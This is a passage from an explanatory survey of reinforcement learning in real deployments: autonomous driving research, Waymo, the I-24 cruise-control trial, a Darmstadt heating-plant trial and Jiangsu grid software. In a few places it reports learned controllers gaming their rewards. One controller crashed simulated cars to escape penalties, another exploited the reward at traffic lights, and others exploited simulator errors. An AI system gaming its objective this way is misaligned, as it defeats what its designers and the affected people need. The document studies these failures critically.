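| Crosses safely | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Stays parked | −100 × 0.01 | −1 |
| Crashes halfway | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |

The ranking of single trips is sensible, but RL maximises the average reward across trips. A policy that crashes on 10% of trips averages −0.29, which is better than staying parked. The two score the same when 16.5% of trips end in a crash, which on a 20-metre crossing means a collision every 110 metres.

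The reward can also favour a reckless policy over a careful one. Suppose a careful policy waits for a clear gap, takes 14 seconds, never crashes and has a return of 0.3. If a reckless policy takes 4 seconds and crashes on 4% of trips, its average return is 0.36, so maximizing return would lead RL to the reckless policy.

A larger collision penalty could fix this, but it would have to be about 75 million instead of 10 for driving and parking to break even at the crash rate of US drivers. They average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, a figure cited in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). A policy crashes often early in training, so with that penalty it would do best by never moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or raising the penalty gradually as the policy improves.

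Of the nine reward functions whose returns could be estimated, seven gave a higher return for driving halfway and crashing than for staying parked, although one of the seven was for a racing game. Training still discourages crashes, because a crash forfeits the reward for the rest of the trip, but it does so too weakly. Under the strictest of the nine, driving breaks even with staying parked at about one collision per kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the estimated crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers. A policy trained on such a reward may crash far less often than the break-even rate, but the reward would not rule out one that crashes that often.

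*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from the manual checks by Knox and colleagues. It adds that one of these checks, whether the reward accidentally encourages bad behaviour, is impractical to do by hand for a task as complex as driving.

### Combining imitation with RL

Developers can avoid much of the reward problem through imitation learning, which trains a network to copy human drivers. As with the decision trees that copy a network, small mistakes can lead the car into situations that the examples don't cover. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found in *ChauffeurNet* that 30 million examples were not enough. They added artificial examples of collisions and of leaving the road, with penalties for both, and the resulting model drove a real car. Their method wasn't RL, but it showed that a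 driving policy needs examples of failure as well as good driving.

Four years later, another Waymo team combined imitation with RL. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy to maximise

expected return + λ × average log-probability of the human drivers' actions

The second term is higher when the policy assigns more probability to what the human driver did, and λ sets the term's weight. Human examples guide the policy where they are plentiful, while the policy relies mainly on the reward in unfamiliar situations, so the reward can be simple. It subtracts points when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge, and does not account for progress or traffic rules.

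The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A separate classifier estimated how likely each segment was to end in a collision or near miss if an existing Waymo planner drove it. Other road users followed their recorded paths regardless of what the car did. A segment counted as a failure if the car touched another object or left the road. The table shows the failure rates of policies trained on the hardest 10% of segments, and how far each policy drove compared with the human driver.

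| Training method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | All segments | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| RL alone | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and RL | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest 1% of segments, the combination had 38% fewer failures than the better imitation method. Across all segments it did slightly worse, but the gap was about as large as the typical variation between training runs. The combination also drove shorter distances, so part of its safety gain may come from driving more slowly and meeting fewer hazards in ten seconds. Slow driving alone was not enough, since the policy trained only by RL drove the shortest distance and failed most often overall. In a further test, Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress made the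 car drive noticeably further with little loss of safety.

Replayed traffic also affected the results. Lu and colleagues classified 40 failures of the combined policy. In 15 of them, another vehicle ran into the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been, compared with 6 of 40 for the better imitation method. Real drivers would often have braked, so the replay probably exaggerates the combined policy's failure rate. Another seven of the combined policy's failures involved bad merges or entering the wrong lane, which did not occur in the imitation method's sample. Leaving traffic rules out of the reward could explain these failures.

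A failure rate of 2.81% per ten-second segment is about one failure every six minutes, so the policy was far from ready to drive by itself. Lu and colleagues report no road test.

### Learning from copies of itself

In *self-play*, a policy trains against copies of itself, so the surrounding traffic reacts to it and improves as it does. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple used self-play in a simulator called Gigaflow. Their policy drove 1.6 billion km in under ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors. At their quoted rate of under $5 per million km, this would cost less than about $8,000.

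Each simulated world holds up to 150 road users, including lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, all controlled by one network of six million parameters. The reward covers reaching a goal, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, obeying signals and driving smoothly. The weights on these terms vary at random between road users, so some drive cautiously, others are likely to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The network is not given information about which kind of driver it is facing, so it has to learn to cope with all of them. The program discards up to 80% of its training samples, those in which the action turned out about as well as predicted, so that uneventful driving does not dominate the training.

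The finished policy beat the best specialised programs on three public benchmarks without training on any of them. In CARLA, the policy drives among rule-based cars and faces scripted events, such as a pedestrian darting into the road. The other two, nuPlan and Waymax, start from recordings of real traffic and use simple formulas to make other vehicles respond. On nuPlan, rule-based and search-based planners had previously outperformed purely learned ones, according to *CaRL* (2025), so the result there counts against the view that RL has little to add to existing methods, at least in simulation.

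The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others happened because a simulated vehicle swerved into the car or because the scenario began with a collision already under way. The researchers published videos of the failures so others can check these judgements.

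In a separate long-distance test, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. That is over three times the US average distance between police-reported crashes, but the comparison is weak evidence of safety on real roads. For this test, the team reduced the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion, let the policy act more often and set every road user to prioritise safety. The same policy also controlled the other road users, so none were drunk or distracted.

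At such low failure rates, errors in the simulator start to matter more than errors in driving. The team found that rare software bugs could account for most of the remaining collisions and departures from the road. Gaps less than a millimetre wide in the digital map caused some of the supposed departures. They found these bugs by watching recordings of failures, a method that would miss any bug that hides a collision.

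Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they worked only in simulation and that their policy received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly instead of estimating them from camera images. They write that nobody can make claims about such policies in the physical world until researchers have applied methods for transferring the policies from simulation.

Later work has found weaknesses in the approach. *SHRED* (2026) points out that Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists obey the same equations of motion as its cars, so a pedestrian presumably cannot step sideways. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies built on Gigaflow's ideas and intended for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. They handled intersections without collisions in purpose-built tests but performed worse than Gigaflow on two benchmarks. They also ignored stop signs, exploited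 the reward at traffic lights and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

Self-play can easily encourage the last of these faults, because a policy that always meets copies of itself may learn conventions that people don't follow. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this divergence from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to real-world use. It adds a reward for behaving like a model trained on human driving, which brings back some of the dependence on human data that Gigaflow had removed.

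### Refining large driving models

Many developers now train a single large network to turn camera images into a planned path, an approach called end-to-end driving. They usually start with imitation, then refine the network in *closed loop*, where its own actions determine what it sees next. In *open-loop* training and testing, the network only has to match recorded drives.

*OPTED* (2026) gives two reasons why closed-loop RL is expensive for these models: it needs a very large number of steps, and the simulator has to generate realistic camera images for each one. Developers have found several ways to reduce the cost:

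- *CLEAR* (2026) keeps the path that the imitation-trained model proposes and uses RL to learn corrections to it in CARLA.
- *AXE* (2026) leaves the model's 48.3 million parameters unchanged and trains about half a million extra ones with RL, in 1,761 simulated scenes. A penalty keeps the new policy close to the old one.
- *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) first trains a teacher in Gigaflow, without images. The camera-based model then drives in simulation, and the teacher shows it what it should have done in the situations it reaches.

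On HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark, the model with a self-play teacher scored 14.6 points higher than one trained only by copying. It scored 3.1 points higher than a model trained the same way but with one learning car per scene instead of many. Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting the model in situations it had reached itself, and a smaller part came from the interaction between many learners.

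Other experiments also suggest that closed-loop practice matters more than whether RL is used. *Lao Siji* (2026) improved an existing driver-assistance model without RL, by showing it how to correct its own steering errors. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measured how often models got safely past a point of conflict with another road user. More open-loop training reduced the success rate of one model, AutoVLA, from 60% to 23%, and two rounds of closed-loop training then raised it to 79%. The success rate of a second model, ReCogDrive, rose from 15% to 43% with open-loop training and to 86% with closed-loop training.

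Before any of this training, a third model, LAW, had a perfect collision record in the easier comparison scenarios, but only because it hardly moved. Its progress score was 0.04, against 0.75 and 0.95 for the other two models. A collision rate is therefore of little use unless the developers also report how far the car drove.

Developers have published very little evidence of how these refined models perform on roads. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a large driving model refined with RL and includes a demonstration in a real vehicle, which shows that the model can run in a car but not how often it fails. *X-World 1.6* (2026) reports that the developer's road testers noticed qualitative improvements after closed-loop training, but gives no failure rates.

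### Where companies use RL

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the fullest account of RL in a driverless system that carries passengers. Waymo uses RL to train its driving software in simulation, rewarding and penalising its actions. A separate model, the Critic, supplies feedback during this training and searches records of real driving for poor behaviour. Engineers use the cases it finds to create examples of better driving, retrain the software and test it in simulation. Waymo releases the new version only after a safety review.

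On the road, a separate validation layer in Waymo's system checks every path the software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo presents this layer as its answer to the opacity of driving networks, although the layer does not make the network easier to understand. In a 2026 post, Waymo argues that a single network that turns camera input into steering commands could fail in ways nobody can explain. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports similar criticism from a Waymo vice president. Waymo has a commercial reason to make this argument because it competes with companies that rely on such networks.

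This layer also uses RL techniques, according to the same post. Engineers can analyse a fixed rule such as the stopping-distance check, but a learned judgement about whether another driver will give way needs separate testing. Waymo does not say which parts of the layer are learned.

Researchers also use RL to generate traffic for testing. In *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving* (2024), Peng, Luo and colleagues at Waymo and the University of California, Los Angeles, used it to refine simulated road users that had learned by imitation. The refined road users collided less often and gave a better measure of how well a driving program performs. The team aimed to make traffic realistic, unlike the deliberately dangerous test traffic described earlier.

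Waymo's software, simulator and Critic all derive from the same underlying model. The company says that without a good Critic, the software risks "grading its own homework", but the shared origin could reproduce part of that problem. If the model is wrong about how cyclists behave in snow, for example, the software could make the mistake, the simulator could fail to expose it and the Critic could miss it. Real driving provides an independent check, but only for situations the cars encounter.

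Other companies disclose less. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the company uses self-play to prepare its autonomous trucks for rare combinations of events. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes using RL in a learned simulator to refine a driving model trained by imitation. *X-World 1.6* outlines a similar method, with rewards for safety, progress, comfort and staying centred in the lane, but says these details come from public research and are not the settings of its in-house system.

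Waymo's two posts do not give the reward, the balance between imitation and RL in training, or how often the validation layer overrides the driving software. They also contain no comparison of the same system with and without RL. The crash record of Waymo's fleet reflects the sensors, maps, driving software and validation layer together, so outsiders cannot tell how much RL contributes to it.

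## Field trials on a highway and in a factory

Two field trials show what RL adds more clearly than Waymo's crash record does, because their developers describe what the policy controlled, what could override it and how it performed. In November 2022, a policy adjusted the cruise control of about a hundred cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Later, another policy ran the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt for three days.

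### Waves in traffic

Dense traffic often slows to a crawl and speeds up again for no visible reason. One driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and the disturbance grows as it travels back through the queue. Engineers call such traffic string-unstable. The repeated braking and accelerating wastes fuel. A car that leaves a larger gap and holds a steadier speed can absorb part of the disturbance, which also helps the drivers behind it.

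A university consortium called CIRCLES, led by the University of California, Berkeley, set out to do this with automated cars. Its target was energy savings of at least 10%, according to a U.S. Department of Energy project overview. The department paid $3.5 million of the project's three-year, $5 million budget.

### Training on recorded drives

In *Deploying Traffic Smoothing Cruise Controllers Learned from Trajectory Data*, Lichtle, Vinitsky and colleagues (2022) built a simulator around recorded drives because a full simulation of the highway would have needed thousands of vehicles and a long calibration. They recorded 60 westbound drives on I-24, covering 772 km in 8.8 hours. In the simulator, the first car replays one of these drives, the controlled car follows it, and five simulated human drivers follow the controlled car. The simulator has only one lane and runs about 2,000 steps per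 second.

Replay is less of a problem here than in the Waymo experiments, because the recorded car is in front and drivers seldom react to the car behind them. The first simulator's lack of lane changes is more serious, because other drivers are more likely to cut in when the gap is larger. The team later added a model of lane changes to test how the controllers handled them.

The simulated humans follow a standard formula, the Intelligent Driver Model:

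acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ the preferred speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the gap the driver wants, which grows when the car ahead is slower. The constants a and δ set how strongly the driver responds. With invented but plausible values (a = 1.3 m/s², v₀ = 35 m/s, δ = 4), a driver cruising at 20 m/s keeps a gap of about 23 m. If the car ahead drops to 18 m/s, s* might rise from 22 m to 34 m, and the driver brakes at 1.7 m/s². The researchers chose constants that make disturbances like this one grow from car to car in congestion, as they do on the real road.

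Lichtle and colleagues trained the policy with PPO, the algorithm also used in several of the grid experiments. PPO uses a second network to estimate future reward, and the team gave this network extra information, such as the energy used so far. The car doesn't need the second network after training.

Designing the reward took several attempts. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) lists five versions of the controller. The first reward only subtracted points, for fuel use and for harsh acceleration, so the controller learned to crash the simulated cars to avoid further penalties. If it loses 0.1 points per step, for example, a run of 1,000 steps scores −100, while a crash after 50 steps scores −5. The second version added a point for every step and a penalty for gaps that were too small or too large. The cars still crashed, and most of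 the controllers worsened fuel economy.

The crashes stopped with the third version, which counted the fuel used by the car and the 24 simulated drivers behind it, and looked further ahead. That policy kept the largest gap the limits allowed, so the fourth version added a penalty for large gaps. Knox and colleagues had found that other driving rewards were also designed by trial and error. Counting the fuel of the drivers behind did not always help, since Lichtle and colleagues had obtained better results in their smaller simulator by counting only the controlled car's fuel.

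### Four cars first

Before the large trial, Lichtle and colleagues tested an early policy on four Toyota RAV4s. The policy computed an acceleration from the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. A hand-designed safety controller called FollowerStopper lowered the resulting speed command when the gap was too small.

FollowerStopper's thresholds resemble the stopping distance in the earlier braking example. Suppose the car is closing on the one ahead at 5 m/s. With Jang and colleagues' settings, FollowerStopper commands a full stop if the gap is below 4.5 + 5²/(2 × 1.5), or 12.8 m. If the gap is above 6 + 5²/(2 × 0.5), or 31 m, it passes on the policy's speed unchanged. In between, it commands an intermediate speed.

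The researchers gave the policy control in stages. First, the car followed a "ghost", a recorded vehicle that existed only in its sensor data, so there was no real car ahead to hit if the controller failed. Next, a human driver on a quiet road carried out the policy's instructions and could refuse any that seemed unsafe. The policy then drove by itself, first on a quiet road and then on I-24. There, the four cars travelled in formation with seven human-driven cars, while other traffic kept cutting in.

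In the simulator, the policy had improved average fuel economy by 11% in congested traffic. The road test instead checked whether the real cars kept the time gap that the simulator predicted, and they did. This is good evidence that the policy's behaviour transferred to real cars, but it doesn't show that fuel economy improved by 11% on the road. Lichtle and colleagues expected smaller savings in more complex settings, because of cut-ins, imperfect models of human drivers and cars that don't carry out commands exactly.

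### A hundred cars on cruise control

The main trial ran from 14 to 18 November 2022. Jang and colleagues state that the RL controller ran on 100 Nissan Rogues, but their schedule lists 100 only for the Friday and "80+" for the Wednesday and Thursday. A separate group of Toyotas ran a different controller. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes one more car in the same experiment, which followed hand-designed rules. The trial is usually described as having 100 automated cars, but the Nissans alone would account for all of them.

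The policy in the Nissans changed two settings of the manufacturer's cruise control: the maximum speed and the following gap, which could be about 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds. It could not operate the brakes or the accelerator, and the cruise control kept the distance to the car ahead as usual. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that this gave the policy less influence over the car, but it allowed them to use many more cars and rely on the manufacturer's safety functions.

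The final policy received the car's speed and recent accelerations, the current cruise settings, a signal for whether any vehicle was within about 80 m, and a target speed from a central server. It did not receive the distance to the car ahead, because the team wanted a controller that would work on as many types of vehicle as possible. The server relied on average speeds for stretches of road 500 to 800 m long, and these figures were about three minutes old, long enough for a car at 40 mph to travel two miles.

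Two further limits applied to the speed setting. After drivers complained about comfort, the team kept the setting between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the previous second. A second rule kept it between 20 and 73 mph. At 40 mph, a request for 70 became 45, and a request for 10 became 25. At 5 mph in a jam, the first rule allowed at most 10, but the second raised the setting to 20. The car then depended on the manufacturer's distance-keeping to keep it from accelerating into the car ahead.

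A trained driver steered each car and could take over. Of 702 people who answered the recruitment call, 170 completed the training. The drivers mattered because a failure could have caused a rear-end collision in the morning rush hour. Jang and colleagues describe simulations, test drives and layers of protection, but no mathematical proof that the policy was safe. The trial could go ahead without such a proof because the policy had so little authority over the cars.

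### A week of software faults

The table summarises the schedule and the faults that Jang and colleagues list for the Nissans.

| Day | Main fleet | Also testing RL | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 80+ cars on ordinary cruise control | 5 cars | Delayed commands; server sent default values or nothing; setting went to 59 mph at a full stop; unreliable detection of direction |
| Tuesday | None, because of bad weather | 8 cars | None listed |
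| Wednesday | 80+ cars with RL | 10 cars | Some eastbound positions read as westbound; server offline for about 10 minutes |
| Thursday | 80+ cars with RL | 10 cars | Server slow or silent |
| Friday | 100 cars with RL | None | None listed |

The policy was meant to run only on the westbound side, where the morning jam was, so the software had to determine each car's direction of travel. The first version compared each GPS reading with the previous one. When a car stood still, small GPS errors could make it appear to move the wrong way, and the policy switched off in the traffic it was meant to smooth. The final version compared the last ten readings with a map of the road and took a majority vote.

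As far as the descriptions show, every fault was in the software around the neural network. These faults left the policy only one fault-free day with the full fleet. Engineering effort was the main obstacle in this trial, and any controller that depended on a server and a connection to the car's internal network would have needed most of that effort. The 59 mph setting at a standstill could have been dangerous, though, in a car whose own cruise control did not maintain a distance from the car ahead.

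### What the cameras recorded

A system of 276 cameras tracked every vehicle on a 4.2-mile stretch of the highway and produced about 600,000 tracks each morning. Most tracks were short, and the average one lasted 18 seconds and covered 311 m. The researchers estimated the vehicles' fuel use rather than measuring it, using energy models based on each vehicle's type, speed and acceleration and the slope of the road.

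Jang and colleagues also could not know what the traffic would have done without the controlled cars, so they instead compared vehicles at different distances behind the nearest controlled car. Vehicles close behind one had steadier speeds and lower estimated fuel consumption than those further back. On the Friday, the researchers measured how widely speeds and accelerations varied in slower traffic. This measure was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 m behind a controlled car and 14.40 for those between 300 and 600 m behind. It grows with the square of the area that the data points cover, so the area was about 16% smaller for the closer group.

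Successful smoothing would produce these patterns, but they could also have other causes. Vehicles close behind a controlled car drove more slowly on average, and a slower car can burn less fuel per second without burning less per kilometre. For example, a car burning 1.0 ml per second at 20 m/s uses 50 ml per kilometre, while one burning 1.2 ml per second at 25 m/s uses only 48 ml. Congestion also distorts the comparison. Cars are closer together in dense traffic, so the readings taken just behind a controlled car come disproportionately from slow traffic.

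Jang and colleagues reject comparing different days to measure energy savings, because traffic varies too much. They nevertheless compare Friday's speeds with those of Monday and Tuesday, and find that speeds varied less on Friday. Tuesday was a poor baseline because the weather was bad and, according to the schedule, eight automated cars were testing the policy that day, although the analysis treats it as a day without any. The researchers call their findings preliminary and write that further analysis may change them.

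The headline energy gain of 9% comes from a simulated traffic jam, based on a recorded drive, in which 4% of the cars ran the policy. Fuel economy rose by 9.1%, which means about 8.3% less fuel for the same distance. BrainAI Pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a Berkeley blog post, reports savings of 15–20% around the controlled vehicles and attributes them to the field tests. Those tests did not compare any car's fuel use with what it would have been otherwise, so this figure, too, is at best an indirect estimate.

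An older set of experiments gave a clearer measurement than the highway trial because it compared traffic with the controller on and off, which the highway trial did not. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), 21 people and one automated car drove in a single lane on a circular track. The paper reports that fuel use fell by 42.5%, 22.1% and 28.1% in three experiments once the automated car began to smooth the traffic. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) adds that the fuel figure of about 43% came from the diagnostic ports of all the vehicles. Throughput rose in two of the experiments and fell by 2.5% in the third. When the automated car went back to human control at the end, the stop-and-go wave returned.

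The best-measured benefit of traffic smoothing comes from the circular track, where the controllers used hand-designed rules rather than RL. Savings on a highway would probably be smaller, because nobody on the track could change lanes and every wave returned to the same automated car. A highway trial could make a similar comparison by switching the whole fleet between RL and ordinary cruise control at random times, but it would need many more than three mornings.

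### Hand-designed rivals

Before the trial, the team compared its RL policy with the hand-designed controllers in three simulated situations, again with 4% of cars under control. The table shows how much each controller reduced the traffic's fuel use per mile, compared with having no controlled cars. The ranges cover two versions of the server's speed planner, and the letters are the team's labels.

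| Controller | Bottleneck | Stop-and-go wave | Free-flowing traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL, as installed | 2.9% | 17.5–23.0% | About 0% |
| Hand-designed, version A | 4.0–4.9% | 9.3–10.7% | 14.5% |
| Hand-designed, version F | 1.1–1.3% | 12.2–14.9% | 15.7–15.8% |

RL did best in the stop-and-go wave, the project's focus, and version A did better in the bottleneck. In free-flowing traffic, the hand-designed controllers' savings came with average speeds 12–15% lower, which few drivers would accept. One RL policy slowed free-flowing traffic even more, by over a quarter, so the team used it only below 60 mph and switched to a second RL policy above that speed. These comparisons rest on very few recorded drives, so differences of a few percentage points may not mean much.

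RL had a more practical advantage in an earlier simulation of a California freeway. A single policy, working from its own observations, performed about as well as FollowerStopper at every traffic speed tested, whereas engineers had to give FollowerStopper the right speed each time. Nobody has published a road comparison that would show whether such advantages hold in real traffic. Hayat and colleagues report that their single car with a hand-designed controller also reduced oscillations in one of four lanes on I-24.

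Even proven fuel savings might not persuade anyone to buy the controller. In simulations of the third version, fuel economy rose by 27% for the controlled car and by 20% across all the traffic. If that traffic consists of the controlled car and the 24 drivers behind it, the buyer gets only about 5% of the total benefit. A road authority might have reason to pay for the controller, but private buyers would be paying mostly for other people's fuel savings, an obstacle unrelated to opacity or safety.

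### Three days in a factory

The heating network at the Technical University of Darmstadt has two combined heat and power units, a gas boiler and a storage tank. Lademann and colleagues describe a trial in which an RL policy decided which heat sources to run and whether to charge or discharge the tank, while existing local controllers still operated the pumps and valves. Each of the four devices had three options, so the policy chose among 81 combinations every three minutes.

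Two safeguards limited the policy. An action mask prevented it from switching off a heat and power unit until the unit had run for three hours. Control also fell back to the old rules when the temperature in the middle of the buffer, a second, passive tank, left the permitted range, which was 45 to 85 °C in production mode. The policy regained control once the temperature was back within the range.

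The team trained the policy with PPO in a simulator of the plant, then compared it with the rule-based controller over 90 simulated days and three days of real operation.

| Measure | Rules, simulated | RL, simulated | Rules, real | RL, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
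| Average run of heat and power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, RL cut the operating cost by 18%. In the real plant, the operating cost with RL was nearly 4% higher than under the rules, and the water was further below its target temperature. Of the five measures, only emissions were still slightly better than under the rules.

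The fallback had a different purpose, so it did not prevent the temperature shortfall. The target in production mode was 70 °C at the top of the buffer tank, while the fallback took over when the middle of the tank fell below 45 °C. The water could be several degrees too cool for the factory's processes without triggering it. A narrower range would have protected the supply better, but the fallback rules would have run the plant more of the time. The RL results may include some periods under the fallback, since Lademann and colleagues counted the whole three days and do not report how often it took over.

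### Why the saving disappeared

The simulator seemed the likely cause, given its errors of 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. Calibration had also pushed several of its adjustable parameters to the edge of their permitted ranges, which suggests that they were compensating for faulty measurements or for something the model represented incorrectly.

Errors of this size can greatly affect cost, because the plant pays for gas and earns or saves money with the electricity it generates. Suppose the simulator predicts €100 for gas and €60 of income from electricity, a net cost of €40. If the real plant uses 5% more gas and generates 6% less electricity, the net cost is €48.60, more than 21% higher than predicted.

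The same errors should also affect the rule-based controller, but its real cost was 6% lower than in simulation, while RL's was 19% higher. One likely reason is that RL training favours whatever scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because of the simulator's mistakes. Nobody had tuned the old rules to this simulator in the same way. The real and simulated periods also differed in length and conditions, so these percentages don't measure the simulator's error alone.

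The policy had weaknesses that a perfect simulator would not have fixed. It used the storage tank constantly, switched it frequently between charging and discharging, and never started the second heat and power unit. This kept the plant stable but did not take advantage of changes in the electricity price, which was much of the reason for using RL. Lademann and colleagues blame the lack of forecasts in the policy's inputs, a reward that may have given too little weight to long-term costs, and a discount factor that gave too little weight to future savings.

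Training with deliberate disturbances can narrow the gap between simulator and reality. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes an experiment with model cars at a roundabout, in which Jang and others added random noise to the policy's observations and actions during training. The resulting policy cut travel time by 5% compared with one trained without noise. A second team did even better by training against an adversary that chose the disturbances. Such noise prepares a policy for small errors in sensing and control, but it would not have given the Darmstadt policy the price forecasts it lacked.

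### How much three days can show

Three days contain 1,440 decisions but only three daily price cycles, and they cannot include both a full working week and a weekend. The team had used seven-day periods in training to capture weekly patterns. The researchers reproduced the same heat demand and factory conditions for both controllers but could not start both with the same amount of heat in the tanks. A tank that starts full supplies heat that the controller did not have to pay for, and this matters far more over three days than over 90. Lademann and colleagues measured costs per kilowatt-hour to make the runs more comparable, but this only partly corrects the problem.

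Each controller was run only once, so the difference of 0.3 ct/kWh could easily be chance, and a longer trial might reverse it. The trial is therefore weak evidence that RL costs more. The temperature shortfall is harder to attribute to chance because it was more than three times as large under RL as under the rules. It is fairly good evidence that this policy performed worse than the simulator had predicted.

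Safety concerns did not hold this policy back. An automatic fallback could take over without anyone having to react in time, and a bad decision would probably have led to lukewarm water, wasted gas or extra wear. Lademann and colleagues chose a research factory partly because experiments there carry less risk than in a working plant. Although they conclude that the controller was operationally stable, it gave an owner no reason to replace the rules. This is the clearest support so far for the view that adoption is slow because the gain is too small or too hard to obtain.

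Even the simulated saving might not be enough to justify RL at a small plant. At 1.6 ct/kWh, a site that supplies one million kilowatt-hours a year would save €16,000, which might pay for two or three months of an engineer's time. Building and calibrating the simulator could easily take longer. The owner would also have to maintain the old rule-based controller, because the fallback depends on it. A chain of similar plants that could share one simulator, or a much larger site, would have a better case for RL if the saving carried over to real equipment.

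## Learned controllers in regular operation

An owner who keeps a learned controller in regular operation, rather than for a fixed trial period, has decided that it is worth its cost and risk. Writers on RL cite several cases, including a Chinese grid control centre and Google's data centres. The public record supports some much better than others. In one, the program probably only gave advice, and in another it may not have used RL at all.

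### The Jiangsu control centre

In November 2019, researchers from GEIRI North America, an institute in California, installed RL software in the control centre of the Jiangsu Electric Power Company in China. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes how the software received a snapshot of the grid every five minutes from the energy management system, the program that operators use to monitor the network. The software then calculated new voltage settings for five power plants in less than 20 milliseconds. The plants belong to the city of Zhangjiagang's high-voltage grid, which has 45 substations and about 100 lines.

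The policy had to cut the energy lost in the lines by at least 0.5%, keep every voltage between 0.97 and 1.07 times its rated value, and avoid overloading any line. Its settings could range from about 0.9 to 1.1, so the limits on its actions were not enough to keep the voltages in the safe range.

The team collected 7,249 snapshots between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020. The software found valid settings for 99.41% of them and reduced losses by an average of 3.6%. It failed to find valid settings for about 43 snapshots, or one a day. In 1,019 snapshots at least one voltage was outside the band, and the policy fully corrected all but five of these.

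These figures are less reliable than they appear. Six weeks contain 12,096 five-minute intervals, so the snapshots cover only 60% of the period, and Diao and colleagues do not explain the gaps. They also made two extra copies of the data and shuffled them before setting aside 20% for testing. If the copies and originals were pooled, about 96% of the test snapshots had a duplicate in the training data, and a good test score could partly reflect memorization. The 99.41% is more informative, provided the software was processing each snapshot for the first time.

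### Advice or control

It is unclear whether any of these settings were ever applied to a generator. Diao and colleagues call the software "deployed", but they describe their results as numerical simulations in a real-time environment. A power-flow program can calculate the reduction in losses without any change to the equipment. They also mention a separate pilot project, then under way, to apply RL commands "in a closed-loop form" by switching capacitors and reactors in a small zone. They would have had little reason to present this as a new step if the first prototype already controlled the generators.

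The plans for the software also suggest advisory use. It grew out of a framework called Grid Mind. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of this framework on a simulated 14-bus grid. In that design, human operators verify each suggested action before it is carried out. In a set of slides titled *Grid Mind*, Shi and Wang (2019) planned for the program to assist operators in the medium term and become the core of a grid-operating "robot" in the long term.

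Searches in English and Chinese found no later public report on the prototype or the closed-loop pilot. This does not prove that the company dropped either one, because a utility may have good reasons not to discuss its control room. However, two later papers by people who would probably have known of a major success describe the field as undeveloped. *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations* (Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues, 2022), co-written by staff of the Dutch and French transmission operators, calls RL for grid decision support a "research niche" without substantial deployment. In 2024, Shi and colleagues wrote that the use of RL in operational power systems "remains nascent", and Shi had helped to develop the Jiangsu software. The prototype is therefore good evidence that a utility was willing to connect RL software to its live data,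 but not that it let the software run the grid.

Shi and colleagues also list system operators' concerns about such software. Operators ask whether a policy can cope with errors in the grid model, whether its actions remain valid after a line fails, and whether it still works when the system has changed slightly. They also want it to move as little equipment as possible. None of these concerns is about understanding why the policy acts as it does, so the list fits the claim about reliability better than the claim about opacity. However, it is not a survey, and Shi and colleagues may have picked concerns that their experiments could address.

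### The same task without RL

Zhou, Wang and colleagues, most of whom worked at the same institute, asked in *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control* (2020) whether this kind of voltage control needs RL. They used 10,433 snapshots from the same control centre, recorded between January and March 2020, and kept 1,000 for testing. The program had to bring all voltages and line flows within their limits by changing the plants' voltage settings.

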